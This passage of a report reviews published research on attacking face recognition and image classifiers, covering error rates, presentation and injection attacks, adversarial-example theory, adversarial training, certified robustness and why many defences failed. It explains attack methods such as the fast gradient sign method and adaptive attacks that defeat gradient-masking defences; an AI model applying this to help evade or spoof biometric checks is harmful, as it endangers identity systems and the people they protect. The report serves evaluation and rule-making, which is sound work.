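# Attacks on facial recognition and image classifiers: the published evidence and what it implies for deployment rules

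## How face recognition and image classifiers decide, and where they can be attacked

An image classifier sorts pictures into fixed categories, such as types of road sign. A facial recognition system compares pictures of faces to decide whether they show the same person. Phones, banks and border gates use facial recognition to check identity, police forces use it to search for suspects, and cars use image classifiers to interpret camera images. Most current systems of both kinds run on deep neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose internal numbers, called parameters, come from training on large collections of example images.

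People can deliberately make these systems give wrong answers. Some hold a printed photograph in front of the camera or wear a mask. Others feed prepared video into the software in place of the camera's picture, or apply for a passport with a morph, a photograph blended from two faces. Researchers have also produced adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer, often in ways people overlook. Which methods work against a system depends on how it gets from pixels to a decision.

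### From pixels to a category

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high holds 150,528 numbers. The network combines these numbers through many layers, and the last layer outputs one score per category. A standard formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for all categories. Suppose a classifier with three categories outputs a score of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "give way". The shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the program reports a stop sign.

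The percentage a classifier gives each answer shows how that answer's score compares with the others, not how likely it is to be correct. A classifier can give 99% to a wrong answer, and a road-sign classifier without a "none of these" category will label a picture of a cow as a road sign. To change the answer, an attacker has to make another category score higher than the current top one, and the altered picture may look no different to a person.

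### From a face to a match

Face recognition models output an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that two photographs of one person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. This suits a bank that gains customers every day, which could not keep retraining a classifier with one category per customer. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the main steps: the software finds the face in the picture, aligns it to a standard position, computes the embedding and compares it with another. For example, the prototype in *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), designed for crowd monitoring and finding missing people, scales each face to 112 by 112 pixels, and its network reduces the resulting 37,632 colour values to 512 numbers.

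The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings x and y is cosine similarity:

s(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out their lengths, which keeps s between −1 and 1. For example, the two-number embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a similarity of 0. If s reaches a threshold, the system reports a match.

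A threshold means little outside the system it was chosen for. The Drishti prototype reports a match above 0.72, whereas *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance prototype with the same type of network, reports one above 0.35. The Drishti developers chose their threshold using 200 pairs of images, which are enough to reveal gross errors but far too few to establish how often strangers match in a database that can hold up to 50,000 faces.

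Two error rates describe the effect of a threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it rejects. A higher threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so neither rate is informative without the other. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Contamination at the Operating Point* that testers usually fix the FMR first, use the scores from pairs of different people to find the threshold, and then report the FNMR at that threshold. With ten million such pairs and a target FMR of one in a million, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, so a handful of lookalikes determines the setting for everyone.

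The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing test of one-to-one face comparison with a default FMR of one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1* reports that in a category for border photographs, an algorithm ranked just above the middle of more than 350 had an FNMR of 1.08% at that setting.

Such low rates are hard to measure. *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation software, notes that one popular benchmark has only 3,000 pairs of different people, so an FMR of 0.01% would produce less than one false match on average in the whole test. Larger benchmarks reuse the same people, so their comparisons are not all independent. Dai and colleagues calculated that, at an FMR of one in a million, 15.6 million non-matching comparisons in one benchmark were equivalent to only 2.7 million independent ones. Even the looser of the two customary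 rules, which requires ten expected errors, would need ten million independent comparisons at that rate.

### One claimed identity or a whole database

Verification checks a face against one claimed identity (1:1), as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification searches for a face among many (1:N), as when a camera at a stadium entrance compares each visitor with a list of banned people. The difference has a large effect on errors, because every entry in the database is another chance of a false match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard formula for the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people outside the database that nevertheless return somebody:

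FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If a system has an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and searches a database of 100,000 strangers, the chance that any one comparison stays below the threshold is 0.99999. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all 100,000 stay below it is 0.99999 to the power of 100,000, or about 37%. In the other 63% of searches, the system returns at least one false match. The common shortcut of multiplying the database size by the FMR gives 1 here, which is the average number of false matches per search. It approximates the probability of a false match only when the product is far below 1. To keep false alarms near 1% of searches in the same database, the operator would need an FMR of about 1 in 10 million and would have to accept more missed matches. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) also say in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that identification needs a higher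 threshold than verification for the same level of security.

Real searches depart from the formula in several ways. False matches may cluster around people with common-looking faces, so the average stays at one per search but fewer searches produce any. The rate also depends on who is in the database, since NIST found that false match rates vary with age, sex and country of birth. A significant minority of search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, and some adjust the scores so that the FPIR stays constant as the database grows. For these algorithms, only a trial with real searches can measure how often false matches occur.

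Some systems apply no threshold. NIST distinguishes automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where false positives must be rare, from police investigations, where the software returns a ranked list for a person to examine. The list always has a top candidate, even when the person sought is not in the database. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a way to estimate whether that person is in the database, with the aim of reducing wrongful arrests. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews research in which larger databases made the best wrong candidates more convincing by raising their scores, while the scores of true matches stayed largely unchanged.

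Human review catches some of these errors. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had matched, some correctly and some wrongly. The volunteers accepted false matches 8.5% of the time when the pairs had passed only looser threshold settings, and 21% of the time when they had passed the strictest. They also failed to recognise a third of the true matches. The researchers had picked the hardest pairs and withheld the algorithm's verdict, so the percentages do not apply directly to a police office or a border post. But they suggest that when an operator raises the threshold, staff will miss a larger share of the false matches that remain.

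### Following one image through the chain

A customer who opens a bank account from home may have to show that her face matches her passport photograph. Her phone's camera records her face, and the app sends the image to a server. Software there checks the image for signs of a fake, which is called presentation attack detection (PAD), and computes the embedding. It then compares this embedding with that of the passport photograph and checks the resulting score against a threshold to reach a decision. The model was trained earlier by a developer on other people's faces. An attacker can interfere at five places in this process, including the training.

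| Point of attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker must reach |
|---|---|---|
| The object before the camera | The scene itself, with a print, screen, mask or make-up (a presentation attack), or with a sticker on a road sign | The camera's field of view |
| The data after the camera | The image or video on its way to the analysis (an injection attack) | The phone, the app or the connection |
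| The enrolled photograph | The reference picture, for instance by applying with a morph, or its stored embedding | The application process or the database |
| The training data | The examples from which the model learns (poisoning) | The developer's image collection |
| The model and its output | The parameters, the score or the final decision | The developer's or operator's computers |

Engineers often divide the chain into more parts. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) marks nine points between the camera and the decision, with separate entries for the stored reference, the comparison and the score. Its diagram covers a system in use, so it omits the training data. The diagram also shows why one certificate cannot cover the whole chain. The international standard for presentation attacks covers the first point, and a separate European specification covers injection.

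The last column of the table largely explains which attacks occur outside laboratories. Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2023) note in *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* that a presentation attack requires little information about the system and no access to its inner parts, and that photographs of most people's faces are easy to find online. Attacks on those inner parts require some kind of break-in, which ordinary computer security offers defences against. The distinction is less clear for remote identity checks, because the camera and the app run on the attacker's own device.

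Adversarial examples fall under more than one row. An attacker can print the altered image and hold it up to the camera, where distance, angle and lighting affect it, or submit it as a file, which preserves every pixel. A digital experiment therefore does not show how the image would get into a working system. Image classifiers have the same weak points as face recognition except the enrolled photograph, which they do not use.

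### What attackers want and what they know

In an impersonation attack, the attacker wants the system to accept him as someone else, so the score has to rise above the threshold. In an evasion attack, he wants to avoid being recognised as himself, so the score has to stay below it. A stricter threshold therefore makes impersonation harder but evasion easier. Impersonation is the main worry for a bank login, while evasion is the main worry for a watchlist camera. (Kilany and Mahfouz call hiding one's identity "obfuscation" and use "evasion" for any attack on a finished model.) Attacks on image classifiers are similarly divided into targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong category, and untargeted attacks, for which any wrong category will do.

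An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as his goal. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the result. A black-box attacker doesn't know the parameters, but he can build an adversarial example on a different model and rely on transfer, the tendency of an example made for one model to fool another. Kilany and Mahfouz consider white-box attacks less realistic because companies rarely publish their parameters. This reasoning doesn't apply to systems built on publicly released models, such as those Dai and colleagues tested, because anyone can download the parameters.

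### Attacks and ordinary errors

Systems also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) attributed the remaining errors of the best search algorithms largely to ageing, facial injury and poor image quality. Low light alone can cause many errors. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial PAD products on pictures that 634 volunteers took of themselves with three smartphones. In office light, seven of the nine wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of these genuine users on every phone. In low light, only one product stayed below 3% on every phone, and another went from flagging nobody to flagging 66% on its worst phone.

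An FMR likewise describes strangers who make no effort to match. The international standard for measuring such rates, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), excludes people who deliberately try to subvert the system. The chance that a person with a good mask will be accepted depends on the mask and the PAD, so only a test with masks can measure it, and it cannot be inferred from an FMR of, say, one in a million.

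The two overlap in one case, when an attacker tries many faces. An attacker content to pass as any enrolled person benefits from every additional entry, as in the 63% example. In *Defining Security Limits in Biometrics*, Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues (2025) calculate the odds from the FMR and the size of the database, and conclude that current systems fall short of the required security even with small databases. However, their calculation assumes unlimited attempts, and a login that locks after a few failures removes much of the danger.

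### Three types of test

How much a result reveals about a system in use depends on the type of evaluation, and ISO/IEC distinguishes three. A technology test runs algorithms on stored images. A scenario test measures a complete system with a group of people in a prototype or simulated application, and an operational test measures a system in its actual setting with its real users.

Technology tests are cheap and repeatable, and they can compare hundreds of algorithms on identical images, as NIST's comparison did. They leave out the camera, the room and the user's behaviour. They can also overstate a model's accuracy when its training data overlaps with the test data. Dai and colleagues flagged people in one large test collection who also appeared in the training data. When they removed those people from the test, the FNMR of an unchanged model rose 3.6-fold at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and 13.9-fold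 at 1 in a million. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect.

Howard and colleagues' study of lighting is a scenario test. It used real phones and real people, which revealed the failures in low light, while staff controlled the lighting and knew who each volunteer was. Testers can add volunteers with masks or prints to such a study and count how many get through. That count applies only to the masks and prints tested and does not measure how often criminals would try them.

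Only an operational test captures the real mix of users, devices and staff. It is also the hardest test to interpret for attacks, because the operator seldom has independent proof of who each person was, and the system records a successful impostor as an ordinary acceptance. The standard for operational tests, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2012), does not address vulnerability testing.

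## Theory: why a small change to an image can change the answer

An image has so many pixels that changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived this effect from a very simple model and used it to make adversarial examples quickly. Later work explains part of why trained networks are vulnerable and offers some defences, but each protects against only certain kinds of change.

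### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Write the pixel values as x, the weights as w and the score as w · x, and let the score measure how far "speed limit" is ahead of "stop". If an attacker adds a small change η to the picture, the new score is

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every value by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where the weight is negative. This change is η = ε sign(w), where w is the vector of weights. With n pixel values and a mean absolute weight of m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

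The 224 by 224 colour picture in the previous section has 150,528 values. One brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a person would be unlikely to see any difference if every value moved by one step. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01, moving every value one step in the worst direction shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In the earlier road-sign example, "speed limit" was 2 points behind "stop". After this shift it would be 3.9 points ahead, and softmax would give it about 98% if these were the only two categories.

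Random noise of the same size changes the score very little, because the upward and downward contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, random one-step changes typically shift the score by about 0.015, almost 400 times less than the worst-case change. A system may therefore classify grainy pictures well and still fail on adversarial examples, so testing it with random noise can't replace testing it with attacks.

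Deep networks are not linear, and the effect of a pixel depends on the rest of the picture. The fast gradient sign method therefore replaces the fixed weights with the gradient, which lists how much the model's error would change if each pixel value rose slightly:

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss (which grows as the answer gets worse), θ is the model's parameters, and y is the correct label. For face recognition, an attacker can instead use the gradient of the cosine similarity, raising the similarity for impersonation or lowering it for evasion. Calculating the gradient directly requires the parameters, so this is a white-box attack.

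The shift of 5.9 depends on the assumed weight of 0.01. The shift grows with the number of pixels only if the weights don't shrink as pixels are added. The algebra doesn't show whether the weights shrink this way in trained networks.

### Training a model on attacks

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the developer makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated it as a min-max problem:

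min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss when a model with parameters θ receives the picture x with a change δ added, and the correct label is y.
- "Max over δ in S" means that the attacker picks the most damaging change from S, the set of allowed changes.
- E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D is the average over pictures and labels drawn from D, the distribution of data that the model should handle.
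- "Min over θ" means that the developer adjusts the parameters to make this average worst-case loss as small as possible.

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and moves the picture back into S whenever a step goes outside. For several test pictures, they started the search from 100,000 random points, and the searches ended at similar loss values. This suggests that much worse changes are hard to find with gradients but does not prove that none exist. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that a developer can usually say only that a specific attack failed to find an adversarial example.

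The choice of S matters even more. Mądry and colleagues let every pixel value change by up to a fixed amount (an L∞ limit). A pair of glasses changes a small part of the picture by a large amount, so it falls outside that set. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) proved in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that making a model more robust under one measure of distance can make it less robust under another. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that adversarially trained face verification models remain open to other kinds of attack. Calling a model "adversarially robust" therefore means little unless the supplier states which changes it allowed and how large they were.

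### Why trained models have this weakness

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, each of which predicts something different. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because engineers design them to behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train. If so, the score should change almost linearly as a picture is gradually altered into its adversarial version. A second, geometric explanation is that in a space with very many dimensions, almost every point lies close to some error. Vulnerability should then depend little on the model's design and should grow with image resolution. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the vulnerability to the data, arguing that pictures contain faint patterns that predict the category but that people don't use, and that an attacker changes those patterns.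 If this is right, a new model should be able to learn something useful from the adversarial changes alone.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested near-linearity in networks that consist of many linear pieces joined together. The strict version of the explanation requires an image and its adversarial version to lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, which rules out the strict version, and the network bent more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. However, the network's output can still climb steadily along a path with many small bends, so networks may be linear enough for the fast gradient sign method to work.

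The geometric explanation has stronger mathematics behind it but relies on doubtful assumptions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied artificial data and proved a limit on the average distance to the nearest error. The limit depended on the error rate and not on the model. Shafahi and colleagues later proved a result for pictures. If a classifier assigns less than half of all possible pictures to a class, the share of that class that is either already misclassified or within distance ε of a different answer is at least

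1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Distance here means L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. U is the highest density of the class, and it equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible combinations of pixel values. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is at least 99.3%. A change of that length, spread evenly over 150,528 values, is about two-thirds of a brightness step per value. At this distance, the formula guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 145, because it gives a negative number.

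Real photographs are not evenly spread across the space of possible images, since almost all combinations of pixel values look like static. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes and measured how much of the available space each class filled. The fraction fell exponentially as resolution rose, so U grows and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Yet adversarial examples became easier to make at higher resolution, for both ordinary and hardened networks. Forcing one particular wrong answer was only slightly harder than forcing any wrong answer. The prediction about resolution held even though the assumptions behind the proof did not, and the researchers leave open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible. *From Approximation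 to Emergence* (2026) also treats the geometric theorems as a warning, not as proof that robust classification of real images is impossible.

Ilyas and colleagues supported their explanation with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to a different category, then relabelled it with that wrong category. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog to a person was now labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. When they chose the wrong categories at random, the new model got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When they always changed each category to the same other one, a model that relied on the visible content would have learned the wrong answers, but the new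 model still got 43.7% right. The tiny changes must have contained real information about the categories. This also offers a reason why attacks transfer between models, since models trained separately on similar data are likely to learn the same faint patterns.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only the patterns that a robust model uses, and reported that ordinary training on it gave a fairly robust model. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, but their model got only 2.0% of attacked pictures right, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained model. They concluded that the set still contained fragile patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection. If fragile patterns were as useful as ordinary ones, models should be able to learn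 good general descriptions of pictures from them, beyond the labelling task for which they were extracted.

Crawford and colleagues also found that predictive patterns do not account for every adversarial example. They trained identical networks from different random starting points and checked whether an example made for one affected the others. Many of the weakest attacks worked only on the network they were made for, whereas stronger ones mostly changed patterns that all the networks used. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label, but about 86% of those built to fool only one network went back to the correct one. These single-network examples would probably also be fragile in front of a real camera, though the experiment used only digital files.

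A newer explanation, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), starts from the idea that a network represents more patterns than it has dimensions, so the patterns overlap. For example, one common network calculates 1,000 category scores from only 512 numbers (*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2025). Overlap does little harm when few patterns are active at once, but an attacker can produce a large false signal for one pattern by slightly activating many others. In toy networks with 100 patterns and 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap generally made attacks more damaging and that adversarial training reduced overlap. In a real image classifier, they could measure overlap only indirectly and couldn't change it, so they couldn't test whether it causes the weakness there.

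Overlap and predictive patterns may both be part of the answer. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that adversarial training reduces overlap by making a model drop fragile patterns, which leaves it fewer to store. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines robust classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and concludes that adversarial training does not necessarily make a model see as people do. Gorton and Lewis note that no explanation is widely accepted. The relabelling experiment is still the most direct evidence for any of them. It shows that deleting a few faulty connections would not be enough, because ordinary accuracy partly depends on the same patterns that attackers use.

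### What a certified guarantee covers

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that, for a given picture, no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer. Researchers call this certified robustness, which is unrelated to product certification.

Cohen and colleagues obtained such proofs for large networks with randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent answer. A small deliberate change barely affects the overall mix of noisy copies, so it can alter their vote only slightly. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most frequent answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the answer stays the same for every change with an L2 length below

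R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives about 1.28 and −1.28. With a noise level of 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The software estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the operator can choose. The guarantee covers only whether the answer stays the same within the radius, not whether it is correct.

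A radius of 0.64 is small. An attacker limited to it could change 1,000 pixel values by about 5 brightness steps each. The one-step change to all 150,528 values in the earlier example has an L2 length of about 1.5, more than twice the radius.

Glasses, masks and stickers change an image by far more than the certified radius. Suppose a pair of glasses covers 3,000 of the 50,176 pixels in the same picture and changes each of their colour values by 100 steps. That change has a length of about 37, nearly 60 times the certified radius. A mask covers even more of the picture. Enlarging the radius to include such objects would make the system useless, because two photographs that differ by 25 steps per colour value are also only about 38 apart and could easily show different people. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot support a guarantee for any change longer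 than R. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other shapes of guarantee that researchers have since tried, along with several negative results. The proof doesn't apply to a change as large as a pair of glasses, though a particular pair may still fail to change the system's answer.

The protection also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of unaltered pictures correctly and gave answers that were both correct and certified for 49%. For a radius of 3.0, which required more noise, the figures were 44% and 12%.

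### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that a conflict can exist even with unlimited training data. In their artificial task, one strong signal gives the correct label 95% of the time, and small changes cannot reverse it. Many weak signals each lean only slightly towards the correct label, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every signal a little can reverse all the weak ones together. Any classifier that is right more than 95% of the time has to use the weak signals, so it becomes vulnerable. If its error rate on normal inputs is at most δ and the strong signal is right with probability p, its accuracy under attack is at most

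p / (1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% normal accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% normal accuracy can have at most 76%.

The main reply is that real categories may not overlap as they do in this task. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if examples of different classes always lie a minimum distance apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes up to a size set by that distance. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task where such a classifier exists but only adversarial training finds it. Even when a good classifier exists, a developer may still be unable to train one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that also work on new pictures, and emphasizes the importance of the amount of training data.

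Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into ordinary error and error on pictures that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their training method has a setting that weighs one against the other. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that turning up a setting of this kind raised robust accuracy and lowered normal accuracy for two networks on CIFAR-10. It also presents a method that improved on earlier defences in both kinds of accuracy, so part of the loss of normal accuracy came from poor training methods.

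*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the broadest comparison, compared 186 published robust models with ordinary ones on four standard tests. On unaltered pictures, the robust models were on average 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, depending on the test. Much of this gap arose because the robust models used older or weaker designs. Against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points, and only two robust models were more accurate, both by about 0.4 points. On ImageNet, where every robust model could be compared with an ordinary model of the same design, the gap averaged 8.5 points.

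Bunzel's study is a single-author preprint, some of its figure captions disagree with its tables, and its robust models date from 2024 or earlier. The models also differ in training data and method, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the pattern is too consistent to dismiss. Robustness does not necessarily reduce accuracy, but it has in nearly all published models.

Whether the gain in robustness justifies the loss of normal accuracy depends on the use. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, found that for robots the loss outweighed the gain by a factor of about ten. For face recognition, the relevant loss would be a higher FNMR at the same FMR, meaning more genuine users fail the check. These comparisons of image classifiers and robots did not measure it.

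### What theory can tell a rule-maker

Theory gives good reason to assume that a model has adversarial examples unless its developer can show otherwise. It also suggests that a rule could require a supplier who claims robustness to state which image changes the claim covers, what attack or proof supports it, and how accurate the model was on unaltered images before and after the defence was added.

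The theory cannot give a success rate for real attacks. The 99.3% in the geometric example is the share of pictures that have a wrong answer nearby, not the share of attempts that would succeed. The formulas assume that the attacker can find the right change and deliver it to the model intact. They don't account for the camera, presentation attack detection (PAD), a limit on failed logins or the number of people who would try.

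## Digital experiments: attacks on models inside a computer

In digital experiments, researchers measure how often an attack succeeds by altering image files, feeding them directly into a model and counting the wrong answers. These experiments need no camera or printed object.

### What a success rate depends on

The result of a digital attack depends on which model the researchers attack, which images they use, how much they may change those images, what they know about the model and what they count as success. For image classifiers, they usually report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Most tests allow each colour value to change by only a few brightness steps.

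Face recognition studies more often report an attack success rate. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) defines this rate for evasion as the share of pairs whose similarity falls below the model's threshold, and for impersonation as the share of pairs of different people whose similarity reaches it.

Both rates depend heavily on the threshold. *Adv-TGD* (2026), a study of impersonation, also reports how often unaltered pictures matched the target. The rate averaged 4.31% across four models and two photo collections, and was 13.60% in one case. A bank that sets its FMR at 1 in 10,000 would expect about 0.01%. An attack that does well at such a loose threshold may do much worse at the bank's.

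### White-box, query and transfer attacks

A white-box attacker uses the model's gradient to choose how to change the image, as described in the previous section. Few outsiders can do this to a commercial product, but its developer can, and doing so shows how the model performs against a well-informed attacker.

Black-box attackers have two main options. In a query attack, they send pictures to the system and learn from its answers. If the system returns a similarity score, they can see whether the last change helped; they learn much less from an "accept" or "reject". Many query attacks need thousands of attempts, each depending on the previous answer, so an operator can limit or detect them. In a transfer attack, they prepare the picture on their own models, called surrogates. The operator then has no series of suspicious attempts to notice, but the picture may not fool the target.

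Researchers have known since the field began that an attack built for one model can also fool others. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture, and found barely visible ones for every network they studied. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on different pictures, so keeping a model's parameters secret was never a complete defence.

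Transfer also works against some commercial image classifiers, though the tests can be very small. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used one surrogate to attack Baidu's image recognition service, which distinguishes more than 100,000 categories. Its method beat earlier ones by at least 5%, but the test had only 60 pictures, so a lead of five percentage points amounts to three pictures. The looser of its two success measures counted any change in the top answer, which, with so many categories, could be a switch between two breeds of dog.

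### How robust the best image classifiers are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks. If someone finds a stronger attack on a classifier, the leaderboard also records the lower score. The table shows the best results on three standard image datasets.

| Collection | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Source |
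|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 steps of 255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 steps of 255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 steps of 255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 model on the same leaderboard gets 94.78% of unaltered pictures right and 0.0% under attack. Adversarial training therefore helps a great deal, but the best defended model still gets about a quarter of these small pictures wrong under attack. Progress has also slowed. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% over about six years. The current leader, from 2024, added less than three points.

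More computing power is unlikely to close the gap between models and people. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They used these curves to train the leading CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images. With current methods, matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. More data also brings diminishing returns. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that robustness improved only logarithmically with more data, across models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images.

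The target of 100% may be wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the pictures that had fooled their best model, and the answers suggested that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. The attack had changed what those pictures showed, so the model's "error" was reasonable. The human study was small, but it suggests that 73.71% should be compared with about 90% instead of 100%.

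### Why so many defences failed

Many published defences looked strong only because the attack used to test them was unsuitable. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every pixel value before classification. A tiny change in a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it fails. The adversarial examples still exist, but the test doesn't find them. An attacker who knows about the rounding can look for them by calculating the gradient as if the step were smooth.

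*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this problem obfuscated gradients and found that seven of nine defences from a single leading conference relied on it. Attacks adapted to each defence completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own evaluations, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more defences, most of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. Their developers had often tried attacks that did not target the part of the defence that mattered.

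AutoAttack was meant to set a minimum standard. As *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts, its developers used it to retest more than 50 defended models and often found that the published robust accuracy was over 10 percentage points too high. But a fixed set of attacks can also miss weaknesses. The leaderboard lists three models to which developers added a component called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations inside the network:

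| Model that received the component | Score before | Score after, standard attack | Score after, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Another CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every case, the component seemed to improve the model until someone adapted the attack, and then the score fell. The 62.12% for ImageNet in the earlier table comes from a model with the same component, which Bunzel tested with only the standard attack, so it is best read as an upper limit.

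RobustBench acknowledges that adaptive evaluations are valuable but says they take too long and cannot be standardised, so it restricts which kinds of model may enter. A supplier's defence may fall outside those restrictions, for instance if it filters or cleans images before classification. A sound evaluation of such a product needs people who know how the defence works and have time to design an attack on it. They should also look for signs that their own attack is failing, several of which Athalye and colleagues listed:

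- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
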